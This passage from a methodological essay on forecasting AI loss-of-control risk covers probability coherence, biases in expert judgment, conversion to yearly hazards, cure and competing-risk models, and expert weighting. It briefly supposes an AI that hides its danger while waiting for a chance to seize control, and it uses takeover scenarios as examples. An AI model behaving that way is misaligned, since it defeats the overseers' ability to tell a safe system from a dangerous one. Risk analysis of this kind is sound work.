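Accuracy gives a reason for coherence that doesn't depend on betting. Suppose each probability is scored by the square of its distance from the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, prove that for any incoherent set of probabilities there is a coherent set with a lower total score whatever happens. No set beats a coherent one in this way. The proof covers every scoring rule under which people expect to do best by stating what they believe (a later section applies such rules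 to experts).

Here are the expert's scores for the last two dates, next to the scores for 13.5% on both:

| What happens | 15%, then 12% | 13.5%, then 13.5% |
|---|---|---|
| People lose control by the end of 2028 | 1.49690 | 1.49645 |
| They lose control during 2029 | 0.79690 | 0.76645 |
| They still have control at the end of 2029 | 0.03690 | 0.03645 |

The coherent pair scores better in all three rows, but in two of them the difference is less than a thousandth of a point. Removing a contradiction always improves the score, though the improvement may be small.

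A forecast can be coherent and still be inaccurate. One person might give loss of control probabilities of 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.3% by three successive dates, and another might give 40%, 60% and 70%. Both forecasts pass every coherence test, but they can hardly both be right. In one set of experiments that Collins and colleagues reanalysed, people estimated probabilities about two species of turtle on an imaginary island. Four of them answered 50% to every question. Their answers were perfectly coherent but wrong by about 25 percentage points on average.

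### Why careful people contradict themselves

In October 1980 the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman asked 93 people to suppose that Björn Borg, who had just won his fifth Wimbledon title, reached the 1981 final. 72% of them thought he was more likely to lose the first set *but win the match* than to lose the first set. That is impossible, because every match he wins after losing the first set is also a match in which he loses the first set. People made this mistake because winning the match fit their image of Borg better than losing a set did.

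Adding a plausible cause has a similar effect. When Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students about a man picked at random from a health survey, 58% thought he was more likely to have had a heart attack and be over 55 than to have had a heart attack. When the question combined his heart attack with an unrelated man's age instead, the share fell to 29%. Members of an AI panel will probably make the same mistake with vivid scenarios. They may well find "A company removes human oversight to save money, and its AI systems then seize the power grid" more likely than "AI systems seize the power grid", even though the first is a special case of the second.

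People do much better when the events lie along a single scale. In a question about a runner whose best mile was 4:06, 76% of 96 students ranked a detailed combination of times as more likely than one of its own parts, but none ranked a mile under 4:00 as more likely than a mile under 4:06. A series of dates is more like the mile times, so I expect fewer failures on dates than on events, and an organiser should plan for that.

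*Support Theory* (Tversky and Derek Koehler, 1994) offers a general explanation. People attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and they usually give a higher probability to a more detailed description of the same event. "Death by traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" seems more likely than "death by accident". Listing the possibilities reminds people of some they had forgotten and makes the others more vivid. The probabilities people give add up to about 100% when there are two possibilities, but tend to exceed 100% when there are more.

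One test of the theory is very close to a question about yearly risk. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, described a 67-year-old heart attack patient to 52 physicians in Tel Aviv. Each physician judged one of four outcomes, and the averages were:

| Outcome | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Dies during this hospital stay | 14% |
| Survives the stay but dies within a year | 26% |
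| Lives more than one year but less than ten | 55% |
| Lives more than ten years | 69% |
| Total | 164% |

No physician gave inconsistent answers, since each gave only one number, but the four averages can't all be right. The problem disappeared when there were only two outcomes. Of 149 medical students in Toronto, half judged the chance that the same patient would survive the hospital stay, and half judged the chance that he would die. Their averages were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%. A panel that asks about 2027, 2028 and 2029 on separate pages may therefore get three probabilities that are each too high.

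Making the answers add up to 100% doesn't fully solve this. Redelmeier and colleagues gave 59 hospital doctors at Stanford a case of abdominal pain and told them that the probabilities had to total 100%. Half saw two diagnoses and "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" 50% on average. The others saw three more diagnoses, and gave those three plus "none of the above" a total of 69%. The six-box layout could push up the total probability of losing control by 2031 in the same way, because it splits that outcome into five boxes and leaves everything else in one.

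A simple safeguard is to ask first how likely people are to lose control by the end of 2031, and how likely they are not to. If an expert says 15% and then puts a total of 27 points across the five boxes, the organisers should show her both figures and let her choose. Redelmeier and colleagues recommend comparing possibilities at similar levels of detail, so the organisers could also split the sixth box into later periods and "never".

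People also tend to neglect the length of the period, as some of the AI surveys in the previous section suggested. In early 2012 Barbara Mellers and her colleagues asked forecasters whether the Assad regime in Syria would fall. Ordinary forecasters gave it a 40% chance of falling within three months, and a separate group of them gave it 41% within six. If the risk were steady, 41% over six months would mean about 23% over three. Superforecasters gave 15% for three months and 24% for six. This question was an extreme case, and ordinary forecasters paid more attention to the period on other questions.

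Yet 40% and 41% pass the test on dates. They are coherent if someone thought nearly all the danger fell in the first three months, but probably few people did. Catching this kind of mistake requires the yearly hazards calculated in the next section.

### Repairing a contradiction

If an expert's numbers contradict each other, the organisers should take them back to the expert before doing any mathematics with them. People usually accept the correction. When Tversky and Kahneman confronted 24 physicians with errors like the one about heart attacks, the physicians did not defend their answers, and most seemed surprised and dismayed. How the organisers explain the problem also matters. In a puzzle about rolls of a die, 76% of 88 students preferred the correct argument when they saw it beside the tempting but wrong one, but a similar argument worked much less well for a question about a woman's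 job and politics.

So the organisers should put the clashing answers side by side, state the rule in one sentence, and ask which answer she wants to change, without suggesting a new number. They should keep the original figures, the new ones and her reason for the change.

Her reason may reveal a misunderstanding that a formula could not detect. For example, the expert who gave 4%, 15% and 12% might explain that she thought people could regain control during 2029. She was giving the chance that control would be *missing* on each date, but the question was about permanent loss. Once she understands this, she might answer 3%, 9% and 11%.

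If she can't be reached or won't choose, the organisers can replace her answers with the nearest coherent ones, a method known as the coherent approximation principle. "Nearest" means that the sum of the squared changes is as small as possible. For 4%, 15% and 12%, it works like this:

1. Find neighbouring dates where the probability falls. Here it falls from 15% to 12%.
2. Replace both figures with their average: (15 + 12) ÷ 2 = 13.5.
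3. Check the earlier dates again. 4% is below 13.5%, so the repair is finished: 4%, 13.5% and 13.5%.

The squared changes add up to 4.5 (1.5² + 1.5²). Raising the 12% to 15%, or lowering the 15% to 12%, would have given a total of 9. If the first figure had been 14% instead of 4%, it would be above 13.5%, so the organisers would have to average all three figures, which gives 13.7% for each date.

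The repaired answers imply zero risk during 2029, which the expert almost certainly doesn't believe. The organisers can use them in an average as a stopgap, but should mark them as repaired and not quote them as her opinion.

Mathematical repair is more questionable when the inconsistent numbers include a conditional probability. Her answers were 30% for superintelligence, 50% for loss of control given superintelligence, and 5% for loss of control overall. The nearest coherent answers are about 26%, 48% and 12.6%. This repair multiplies her overall risk by two and a half and barely changes the other two numbers, because that is the smallest change in percentage points. But she might have been quite sure of the 5% and have picked the 50% without much thought.

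Organisers should also repair each person's answers before averaging across people. Pettigrew (2017), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, examines which should come first. Suppose one expert gives 15% and 12% for the last two dates, and another gives 10% and 14%. Averaging first gives 12.5% and 13%, which hides the first expert's contradiction. Repairing first changes both of that expert's answers to 13.5%, and the averages become 11.75% and 13.75%. The risk during 2029 is then two percentage points, compared with half a point when averaging comes first.

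### Giving incoherent experts less weight

The 2008 paper *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts*, by Predd and colleagues, describes a way to combine forecasts from people who contradict themselves or skip questions. Collins and colleagues report that giving more coherent people more weight made group forecasts of sports and economics more accurate. Organisers can do this without test questions or a record of past forecasts, as long as each person gives two or more logically related answers.

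One common formula sets a person's weight at *e* to the power of −*βd*, where *d* is the distance between the original answers and the repaired ones (the square root of the summed squared changes, with probabilities written as decimals). A larger *β* penalizes incoherence more heavily. An expert whose answers are coherent has a weight of 1. For the expert with 4%, 15% and 12%, *d* is about 0.021, so her weight is 0.81 when *β* is 10 and 0.12 when *β* is 100.

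Decent evidence suggests that this can work. Collins and colleagues tested several formulas on data from two earlier projects. In one, 58 psychology students gave probabilities for related statements on 60 topics, such as whether Neil Armstrong, Buzz Aldrin or either of them was the first man on the moon. In the other, 2,858 people answered the questions about turtles. Compared with equal weights, coherence weighting reduced the average error by up to 21.4% for the students and up to 38.0% for the larger group. These were the best results among many combinations of formula, harshness and group size, so a panel that had to choose its settings in advance should expect a smaller reduction.

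Other studies disagree about how closely coherence and accuracy are related. In *How generalizable is good judgment?*, Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017) note that most earlier work found only a weak connection between the two in individuals, although weighting by coherence had improved group forecasts by more than 30% in some studies. In *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters*, Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein (2025) gave people a questionnaire on the rules of probability. Those who scored higher were more accurate in three forecasting tournaments, and their scores predicted accuracy better than any other personal trait the researchers measured.

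Much of this may not carry over to loss of control. Collins and colleagues suggest two reasons why coherence weighting works. In the turtle exercise, people could calculate the right answer from the rules of probability alone. In the moon exercise, anyone who *knew* that it was Armstrong would answer 100%, 0% and 100%, and so would be coherent without trying. The weighting worked better when the related statements were far apart, because people who were careful but didn't know the answer could not easily match their earlier answers. But nobody can calculate the probability of losing control from the rules alone, and nobody knows the outcome the way people know who walked on the moon.

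The formula also penalizes worried experts more than unworried ones for the same relative inconsistency. Suppose someone gives 0.4% by the end of 2028 and 0.2% by the end of 2029. The earlier figure is twice the later one, which is a worse contradiction in relative terms than 15% and 12%. But *d* is only 0.0014, so with *β* at 100 this person keeps a weight of 0.87, while the expert who gave 15% and 12% gets 0.12. Weighting a panel this way would lower its average for reasons unrelated to who is better informed.

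A panel on loss of control would do better to treat incoherent answers as a reason to talk to the forecaster again. If the organisers still want to try weighting forecasters by coherence, they should calculate the weights from the answers people gave before any corrections, measure contradictions by ratio as well as in percentage points, and also publish the equally weighted result.

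## Converting dated probabilities into yearly hazards

Once an expert's probabilities fit together, the organisers can work out what they imply for each year. The formulas are easiest to see by counting. Take the expert who gives loss of control a 4% chance by the end of 2027, 9% by the end of 2028 and 15% by the end of 2029, then adds six points for each of the next two years. Imagine 1,000 equally likely worlds in which people have control on 1 January 2027:

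| Year | In control at the start | Lose control during the year | Cumulative probability, F | Survival, S = 1 − F | Yearly hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1,000 | 40 | 4% | 96% | 4.0% |
| 2028 | 960 | 50 | 9% | 91% | 5.2% |
| 2029 | 910 | 60 | 15% | 85% | 6.6% |
| 2030 | 850 | 60 | 21% | 79% | 7.1% |
| 2031 | 790 | 60 | 27% | 73% | 7.6% |

The yearly hazard counts only the worlds that still had control when the year began, so for 2029 it is 60 ÷ 910, or 6.6%. The same sum works on the cumulative probabilities:

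yearly hazard = (F now − F a year ago) ÷ (1 − F a year ago).

Multiplying the yearly chances of keeping control and subtracting the result from 100% converts the hazards back into F. Through 2029 the yearly chances are 96%, 94.8% and 93.4%, which multiply to 85%, so F is 15%. Adding the hazards gives too high a total: the five in the table add up to 30.5%, but the expert's figure for the whole period is 27%.

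Medical statisticians do this with real patients using the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which *Inverse probability of treatment-weighted competing risks analysis* sets out. For each date on which an event occurs, they divide the number of events by the number of patients still at risk and subtract the result from one. They then multiply the results for all the dates together. Unlike their patient counts, the figure of 910 worlds at the start of 2029 is one person's opinion.

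Hazards also reveal mistakes that the coherence tests miss. The ordinary forecasters' figures for the fall of the Assad regime were 40% within three months and 41% within six. Together, these imply that a regime that survived the first three months had only a 1.7% chance (1 ÷ 60) of falling in the next three. Hardly anyone would defend that drop from 40%, so it's worth reading each expert's hazards back to her before she leaves.

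### One rate for a whole period

Many published estimates have only one date, so the formula for yearly hazards has nothing to subtract. The usual solution is to assume that the risk is spread evenly over the period. Suppose it is *r* per year, and cut the year into 100 equal pieces. The chance of getting through one piece is 1 − *r*/100, and the chance of getting through all of them is that number to the power of 100. With smaller and smaller pieces, this approaches *e* to the power of −*r*, where *e* is about 2.718. After *t* years the survival probability is *e* to the power of −*rt*. Setting that equal to 1 − F and solving for *r* gives

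constant rate = −ln(1 − F) ÷ *t*,

where ln is the natural logarithm. For 15% over three years the rate is 5.4% a year.

A yearly rate of *r* converts to a yearly hazard of 1 minus *e* to the power of −*r*, which here is 5.3%. The rate and the hazard are nearly equal when the risk is small, but only the rate can exceed 100%. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models an 18-month race from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at almost everything. By the end of the race, the rate of losing control is 1.20 a month, equivalent to a 70% chance of losing control within a month.

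Dividing the probability by the number of years approximates the yearly hazard reasonably well when the probability is small (15% ÷ 3 is 5%), but poorly when it is large. The race in Gan's model has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, a figure that comes from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. Dividing 75% by 1.5 years gives 50% a year, but the correct constant hazard is 60%.

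A monthly risk that sounds small can add up to a large yearly risk. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggests that the US government could eventually limit each AI company to "less than 1% existential risk per month". If three companies ran at that limit for a year, the total risk would be about 30%.

### The published estimates as yearly hazards

Christiano gave 4% for the first year and 15% for all three, so the later two years must be riskier on average than the first. A 4% hazard in every year would give a total of only 1 − 0.96³, or 11.5%. Under his estimates, 96 of 100 worlds get through the first year and 85 get through all three. If the hazard is the same in years two and three, the probability of getting through each is the square root of 85/96, or 94.1%, so the hazard is 5.9%.

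Analysts often fill gaps this way, with a rate that is constant between one date and the next but can change at each date:

rate between two dates = ln(S at the first date ÷ S at the second) ÷ years between them.

This is a convention, not something Christiano said. If his remaining 11 percentage points are split into five and then six, the hazards are 5.2% and 6.6%, but if they are split into nine and then two, the hazards are 9.4% and 2.3%.

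Even the increase in hazard after the first year could come from rounding. If Christiano rounded 4.5% down to 4% and 12.5% up to 15%, his hazard would be 4.5% in the first year and 4.3% in each of the next two. He is unlikely to have rounded both numbers that way, but the possibility, along with his own disclaimer of precision, is a reason not to base a policy on the difference between 4% and 5.9%.

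Here are some of the estimates from the earlier table, which gives their conditions:

| Estimate | Stated probability | Period | Yearly hazard, if constant within the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, loss of control | 4%; 15% | One year; three years | 4% in year one; 5.9% in years two and three |
| Hubinger, extinction | More than 10% | Ten years | More than 1.05% |
| Turner, extinction or takeover | One in three | Ten years | About 4% |
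| LEAP experts, AI kills over a tenth of humanity, rapid progress | 1%; 5%; 10% | By 2030; 2050; 2100 | 0.22% to 2030; 0.21% to 2050; 0.11% to 2100 |

Turner and Christiano both have a 4% in the last column, but they may not agree about the coming year. Christiano gave 4% for that year, while Turner gave a figure for a decade, which converts to 4% a year if every year is equally dangerous. A constant hazard can differ greatly from the first year's risk. In an earlier section's example, the risk of extinction was 11.2% over ten years but only 0.1% in the first, so the constant hazard of about 1.2% was twelve times the first year's risk.

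The conversion also requires knowing the time period the probability covers. According to Semafor, Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC in September that a 10% chance of extinction was "not unreasonable", but the article gives no period. A 10% chance is equivalent to 1.05% a year if the period is ten years, but 0.14% a year if it runs until 2100.

The start and end dates matter most for short periods. LEAP's forecasters answered in May and June 2026, about 4.6 years before the end of 2030. If some of them took "by 2030" to mean before that year began, they had only 3.6 years in mind, and the first LEAP rate would be 0.28%.

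### Rates that nobody believes

LEAP's medians for slow AI progress, 0.08%, 1% and 2%, convert to about 0.02% a year until 2030, 0.05% until 2050 and 0.02% after that. The rate with slow progress more than doubles in 2030, while the rate with rapid progress stays about the same until 2050. These rates come from group medians, and the medians for 2030 and 2050 may come from different people, so the rates don't establish that slow progress only postpones the dangerous years.

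Suppose there are three experts: the first gives 0.1% by 2030 and 12% by 2050, the second gives 1% and 1.5%, and the third gives 4% and 5%. The medians are 1% and 5%, as in LEAP's rapid scenario, and they imply a rate of 0.21% a year between the two dates. The experts' own rates are 0.63%, 0.03% and 0.05% a year. None of these is close to 0.21%, which is four times their median.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) converts medians from the 2022 forecasting tournament in this way. Domain experts estimated the probability that a genetically engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period. Their median forecasts were 1.22% by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 10.25% by 2100, which the paper converts to yearly risks of 0.18% until 2030, 0.35% from 2030 to 2050, and 0.05% from 2050 to 2100. The yearly risk thus appears to peak between 2030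 and 2050, then fall by six-sevenths. The paper treats this pattern as weak evidence, partly because it comes from only 14 experts.

The remedy is to calculate each person's rates before summarising them. The organisers of a panel on loss of control can do this easily because they have everyone's numbers. Readers of a published survey often have only the medians, so they should describe any rate they calculate as the rate implied by the medians, not as what experts believe.

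### A constant rate is often the wrong model

Extending a constant rate far enough makes any event practically certain. At Hubinger's lower bound of 1.05% a year, the cumulative probability reaches 50% after 66 years and 90% after 219, though he made no claim about those dates. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, show that a civilisation has a chance of avoiding catastrophe forever only if the hazard falls towards zero fast enough for its accumulated total to stay finite.

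The yearly hazard could also rise. In one version of the economic model in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), the hazard of extinction grows with the logarithm of consumption, so steady exponential growth in consumption raises the hazard by the same amount every year. If the hazard is 1% this year and rises by a percentage point a year, the probability of extinction within ten years is 43%, compared with just under 10% if the hazard stays at 1%.

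The most important reason to doubt a constant yearly rate for loss of control is that the danger depends on an event that may not have happened yet. In Christiano's argument, AI research first becomes fully automated and leads to superintelligence, and then people lose control of it. In a simple model with invented numbers, powerful AI has a 20% chance of arriving in each year if it has not arrived before. When it arrives, there is a 30% chance that people lose control that same year and a 70% chance that they keep control permanently.

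In the first year, powerful AI arrives in 200 of 1,000 worlds. People lose control in 60 of them and keep it in 140, and the other 800 worlds are still waiting. In the second year it arrives in 160 of those 800, and people lose control in 48. The counts continue like this:

| After | Still waiting | Arrived, control kept | Control lost | Hazard in that year | Cumulative risk with a constant 6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
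| 1 year | 800 | 140 | 60 | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| 2 years | 640 | 252 | 108 | 5.1% | 11.6% |
| 3 years | 512 | 342 | 146 | 4.3% | 16.9% |
| 10 years | 107 | 625 | 268 | 1.1% | 46.1% |
| 30 years | 1 | 699 | 300 | 0.01% | 84.4% |

The cumulative risk after *t* years is 30% × (1 − 0.8 to the power of *t*). It is 6% after one year, 14.6% after three and 26.8% after ten, and it never passes 30%. The other model gives the same risk after one year and differs by only two points after three, so a panel that forecast only the first three years could hardly tell the two models apart. After ten years, the other model gives 46%.

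The model separates disagreement about when powerful AI will arrive from disagreement about whether people would then lose control, which a single hazard combines. Members of the AI Futures Project have median dates between 2027 and 2030 for AI that fully automates software engineering, and a 20% chance of arrival each year puts the median a little over three years away, in early 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median LEAP expert expects artificial general intelligence by 2050. A 50% chance by then works out to about 2.8% a year. (The true figure is somewhat lower, because the 2050 date assumes that such AI arrives before 2100.) If people still lost control in 30% of arrivals, the risk would be 0.8% in the first year and 7.4% after ten, with the same ceiling of 30%. Two people who agree on that 30% could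 therefore give first-year risks that differ by a factor of seven.

### What the September pair leaves open

The simplest two-stage model, which has a constant yearly chance of arrival, can't reproduce Christiano's September figures. Its three-year risk is always less than three times its one-year risk, but his three-year figure of 15% is 3.75 times his one-year figure of 4%. To match his figures with the 30% unchanged, the chance of arrival would have to rise from 13% in the first year to 24% in each of the next two.

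Three curves show how little the pair determines about later years. All of them pass through exactly 4% after one year and 15% after three, and each keeps the rate from years two and three afterwards:

- With a constant hazard of 5.9% after the first year, the risk after ten years is 44%.
- If people lose control in 60% of arrivals, it is 39%.
- If they lose control in 30% of arrivals, it is 28%.

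If alignment doesn't improve, Christiano's own second-stage figure is probably well above 30%, since he expects people to lose control of any superintelligence they build in that case. But he might expect alignment to improve before superintelligence arrives. His two numbers don't show whether he does, so a ten-year figure would have to come from him directly.

The risk may also be uneven after powerful AI arrives. In Gan's scenario, AI improves slowly for a year and then very quickly, and three quarters of the accumulated hazard falls in the last three months of the 18-month race. After 15 months, the chance that people have already lost control is 29%. A constant hazard with the same total risk of 75% would put it at 69%, so an official who used the constant rate would think most of the danger had passed when most of it was still ahead. Gan chose this concentration as an assumption, and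 the scenario's other inputs are judgments too, but Christiano's expectation of a rapid acceleration also suggests that the risk would be concentrated late.

### Worlds no longer at risk

Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that epidemiologists use to study how long it takes for something to happen, has a name for worlds that have become safe. The *cured fraction* is the share of a group that will never have the event. *A Bayesian Hierarchical Mixture Cure Modelling Framework to Utilize Multiple Survival Datasets*, a study of melanoma patients, notes that "cure" refers to the type of model and need not mean a literal cure. If the cured are at no risk at all, the standard formula is

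S = *π* + (1 − *π*) × S among the uncured,

where *π* is the cured fraction. In the two-stage model *π* is 70%, and survival among the uncured is 0.8 to the power of *t*. After ten years S is 70% + 30% × 10.7%, or 73.2%, which leaves the same 26.8% risk as before.

Plotting the survival probability on a logarithmic scale can help you find the cured fraction. On this scale, a constant hazard is a straight line whose slope is the rate, as *Survivorship curves and existential risk* explains. The curve for the two-stage model starts as steep as the line for a constant 6% hazard, then bends and flattens out at 70%.

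Ignoring the cured makes the others look safer than they are. *A Weibull mixture cure frailty model for high-dimensional covariates* warns that standard models can underestimate the hazard for patients who are still susceptible. In the tenth year of the two-stage model, the hazard averaged over every world still in control is 1.1%. But 606 of those 740 worlds have already received powerful AI safely, and the hazard in the other 134 is still 6%. (A later section explains why a group's average hazard falls in this way even when nobody's own hazard does.)

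People will probably know whether powerful AI has arrived, whereas patients usually can't tell whether they are cured. A government that reaches the tenth year without powerful AI should therefore plan for 6%, not 1.1%. Knowing whether an arrival went well is much harder, because an AI system waiting for a better chance to take control might look just like one that posed no danger.

The model also assumes that a world that receives powerful AI safely stays safe forever. Gan makes the same assumption in the main scenario, on the grounds that a very capable AI still under human control could help to align its successors. That help is not guaranteed. If every world that had received powerful AI safely then faced a 1% risk each year from later systems, the cumulative risk would be 30.5% after ten years and about 45% after thirty, and it would keep rising with no ceiling below 100%.

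Cancer researchers have a similar worry about survival curves that flatten. *Is there a subgroup of long-term evolution among patients* asks whether doctors are seeing "real cures, or just delays". Suppose a treaty halts AI development for five years after year 3. In the two-stage model, the cumulative risk stays at 14.6% until year 8, which looks like a cured fraction of 85%. If the treaty then lapses, the 512 worlds that were waiting return to a hazard of 6%.

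A panel that asks only about the years to 2031 can't distinguish loss of control that comes later from loss of control that never happens. This is another reason to split the last box, "not before 2032", into "later" and "never". If an expert has 73 points in that box and assigns 50 of them to "never", her ceiling, the probability that loss of control ever happens, is 50%, and analysts don't have to guess it from the pattern of her five yearly figures.

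### Events that come first

A *competing risk* is an event that prevents the one you are studying. A patient who dies of a heart attack can't later die of cancer. A permanent halt to AI development would prevent a loss of control, and so would a nuclear war that permanently destroyed the chip industry. *Competing risks and the clinical community* describes each of two risks as a force that draws people from a starting state into its own end state. Both forces act on the same people, so anyone who enters one end state can't enter the other.

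The two-stage model can be extended to include a permanent halt to AI development. Each year, of the worlds that have neither developed powerful AI nor halted, 20% develop it, 5% halt, and 75% remain as they are. The risk of losing control in the first year is still 6%, but the cumulative risk is 13.9% after three years and 22.6% after ten, and it never exceeds 24%. In the long run, 200 of the 1,000 worlds halt and 800 develop powerful AI, and people lose control in 240 of those 800.

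The 30% ceiling from the first version is still correct for a world in which nobody ever halts. Medical researchers make the same distinction. According to *Modelling competing risks in nephrology research*, a probability calculated by ignoring competing events has been read as the probability in "an ideal world where the other types of events do not exist". The 30% is likewise a conditional estimate in the sense used here, while the 24% is all-things-considered, at least with respect to halts. An expert should say which kind of estimate she is giving.

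Competing risks also change the meaning of 1 − F. In the model with halts, 1 − F is 77.4% after ten years, but that includes worlds that have halted for good and can no longer lose control. The denominator of the hazard should exclude them if the question is how dangerous the coming year will be for the worlds still developing AI.

The correction is tiny for LEAP's figures. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that, assuming rapid progress, the median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 10% chance of one caused by AI. Even if every other catastrophe ruled out a later one from AI, the yearly rate after 2050 would rise from 0.11% to at most about 0.12%. Most wouldn't rule it out, since the survivors of a pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity could still build AI.

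The correction can be much larger, and it is easy to overdo. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* wants to know how likely an engineered pandemic is while the world still roughly resembles today's. It estimates from experts' forecasts that there is a 30.1% chance of leaving that state by 2100, mostly because AI transforms the economy. Dividing each pandemic forecast by the chance that the world hasn't left raises the 10.25% for 2100 to about 14.6%, and the yearly rate after 2050 from 0.05% to 0.13%. But the division treats every world that leaves by 2100 as if it had no pandemic *before* leaving. Removing the worlds year by year as they leave, at the same constant rate of exit, gives a rate of only about 0.06%. (The paper makes no use of the later rate in its main model, and it concedes that a constant chance of leaving probably isn't what the forecasters believed.)

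The hardest problem is that halts and dangerous AI are probably connected. The model assumes that halts occur at random across worlds, and *Competing risks data in clinical oncology* calls the equivalent assumption about patients "untestable and unjustifiable". Governments are more likely to stop AI development if it looks dangerous. Some LEAP forecasters expected warning events to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity.

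Suppose again that 200 of 1,000 worlds halt, and that people would have lost control in 300 of the 1,000 without any halts. If the halts happen at random, people lose control in 240 worlds. If all the halts happen in worlds where people would have lost control, people lose control in 100. If cautious governments halt while reckless ones carry on, all 200 halts might happen in worlds where people would have kept control anyway, and people still lose control in 300. The chance of a halt is 20% in all three cases, but the risk ranges from 10% to 30%, so experts need to say what would cause a halt as well as how likely it is.

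### Are yearly rates only for reactors?

A nuclear engineer could object that yearly rates are meant for machines that run in their hundreds. If 400 reactors each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of a meltdown per year, the fleet should average about one meltdown every 25 years, and a regulator can compare that with the record. The US Federal Aviation Administration's limit for catastrophic failures, which the AI Futures Project cites, is one in a billion per flight-hour, and this makes sense because many aircraft fly for many hours. The world will go through the transition to powerful AI only once, so there will be no similar record to compare with a yearly rate.

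That is a good reason not to treat a yearly hazard of losing control as a measured frequency. But the formula at the start of this section doesn't need a fleet, because it only rearranges a person's own probabilities. Somebody who accepts 9% by the end of 2028 and 15% by the end of 2029 has also accepted a hazard of 6.6% for 2029, whether or not the event is ever repeated. A government that still has control in January 2029 needs that hazard more than either cumulative probability.

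The objection is stronger when it concerns the cause of the risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes *state risk*, which accumulates for as long as the world stays in a dangerous condition, from *step risk*, which comes from making a particular change. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) applies this distinction to man-made threats. Running a reactor is mostly a state risk, so running it for twice as long doubles the danger. Training an AI much more capable than any before it is at least partly a step risk, and its danger depends on the size of the step, not how long it takes.

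Suppose the whole transition is one step with a 30% risk. If developers take it over three years, the constant hazard is 11.2% a year. If they take it over thirty years, the hazard is 1.2% a year, and a regulator could report that the yearly risk had fallen by about nine tenths even though the total was still 30%. If the 11.2% were a state risk, thirty years of it would add up to 97%. The same yearly figure therefore supports opposite conclusions about whether to slow down, depending on whether the risk comes from the step or the state.

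Gan's scenario divides the hazard equally between state risk and step risk. Waiting adds some state risk and doesn't by itself reduce step risk, so a delay helps only through what people learn during it. In this scenario, a twelve-month pause at the beginning, while AI is still relatively weak, adds very little risk, and the year of safety research cuts every later hazard by almost two thirds. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 40%. But the 40% was another of the AI Futures Project's judgments, and Gan fitted the productivity of safety research to produce it, so the result is not evidence that a pause would work this well. If the research taught people nothing, the pause would slightly increase the risk.

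A panel can deal with most of this by asking, in addition to the yearly totals, how likely powerful AI is to arrive in each year and how likely people are to lose control if it does. The organisers can then recalculate the risk when the arrival schedule changes, which they can't do with a hazard alone. In the first version of the two-stage model, a treaty that cut the yearly chance of arrival from 20% to 10% would halve the first year's risk to 3% and lower the ten-year risk from 26.8% to 19.5%. The ceiling on total risk would stay at 30% unless people used the extra time to make arrival safer.

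## Scoring experts on questions with known answers

Two experts can give curves that pass every coherence test and still differ tenfold in their probability for 2029. One way to decide whom to trust more is to test both on seed questions, whose answers the organisers know or will soon know but the experts don't. The best-known method for turning the results into weights is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed at Delft University of Technology. Specialists in nuclear safety, volcanoes and public health have used it for decades. Whether it can help with loss of control is much less clear, because nobody can write a seed question about an event that has never happened.

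### Ranges, misses and weights

For each seed question, an expert gives three values. She thinks there is a 5% chance that the true answer is below the first, a 50% chance that it is below the second (her median) and a 95% chance that it is below the third. The three values divide the possible answers into four intervals. If she is well calibrated, the true answer falls in these intervals 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time, respectively.

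The first score, *statistical accuracy*, measures how well her results fit that pattern. It is a p-value, the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, illustrate this by counting how many true values fall outside an expert's 90% ranges. With ten questions, a well-calibrated expert has a 7% chance of three or more such misses, a 1% chance of four or more, and a 0.2% chance of five or more.

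The full test uses all four intervals. Let *s* be the share of the *N* true values that fell in an interval and *p* the share that should have. The organisers calculate

2*N* × the sum of *s* × ln(*s* ÷ *p*) over the four intervals,

and look the result up in a chi-square table with three degrees of freedom.

The second score, *information*, measures how narrow her ranges are. For each question the organisers choose a background range wide enough to hold every expert's answers, with a margin at both ends. They then add up *p* × ln(*p* ÷ *r*) over the four intervals, where *r* is the share of the background range that the interval covers. An expert who spreads her probability evenly over the whole range scores zero.

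Her weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, but it is zero if her statistical accuracy is below a cutoff. To choose the cutoff, the organisers work out the combined forecast that each possible cutoff would produce, score it on the same seed questions, and keep the cutoff whose forecast scores best (Cooke and Goossens, 2008, *TU Delft expert judgment data base*). In theory, the cutoff is also meant to ensure that an expert who wants a large weight does best, in the long run, by stating what she believes.

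### Three experts and ten seeds

Suppose that ten seed questions each ask for a percentage, such as how often a new AI model will pass some test, and that the background range is always 0 to 100. Each expert's ranges are about equally wide every time:

| | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical answer (5%, 50%, 95%) | 30, 45, 70 | 40, 45, 50 | 10, 45, 80 |
| True values in each interval | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0, 5, 5, 0 |
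| Statistical accuracy | 0.68 | 0.0018 | 0.55 |
| Information | 0.58 | 1.76 | 0.12 |
| Product | 0.40 | 0.003 | 0.07 |
| Weight, if the cutoff excludes only B | 85% | 0 | 15% |

For A, the sum is 0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.05) + 0.4 × ln(0.4 ÷ 0.45) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.45), or about 0.075. The empty interval adds nothing. Multiplying by 20 gives 1.5, and a perfectly calibrated expert would get a result at least that high 68% of the time.

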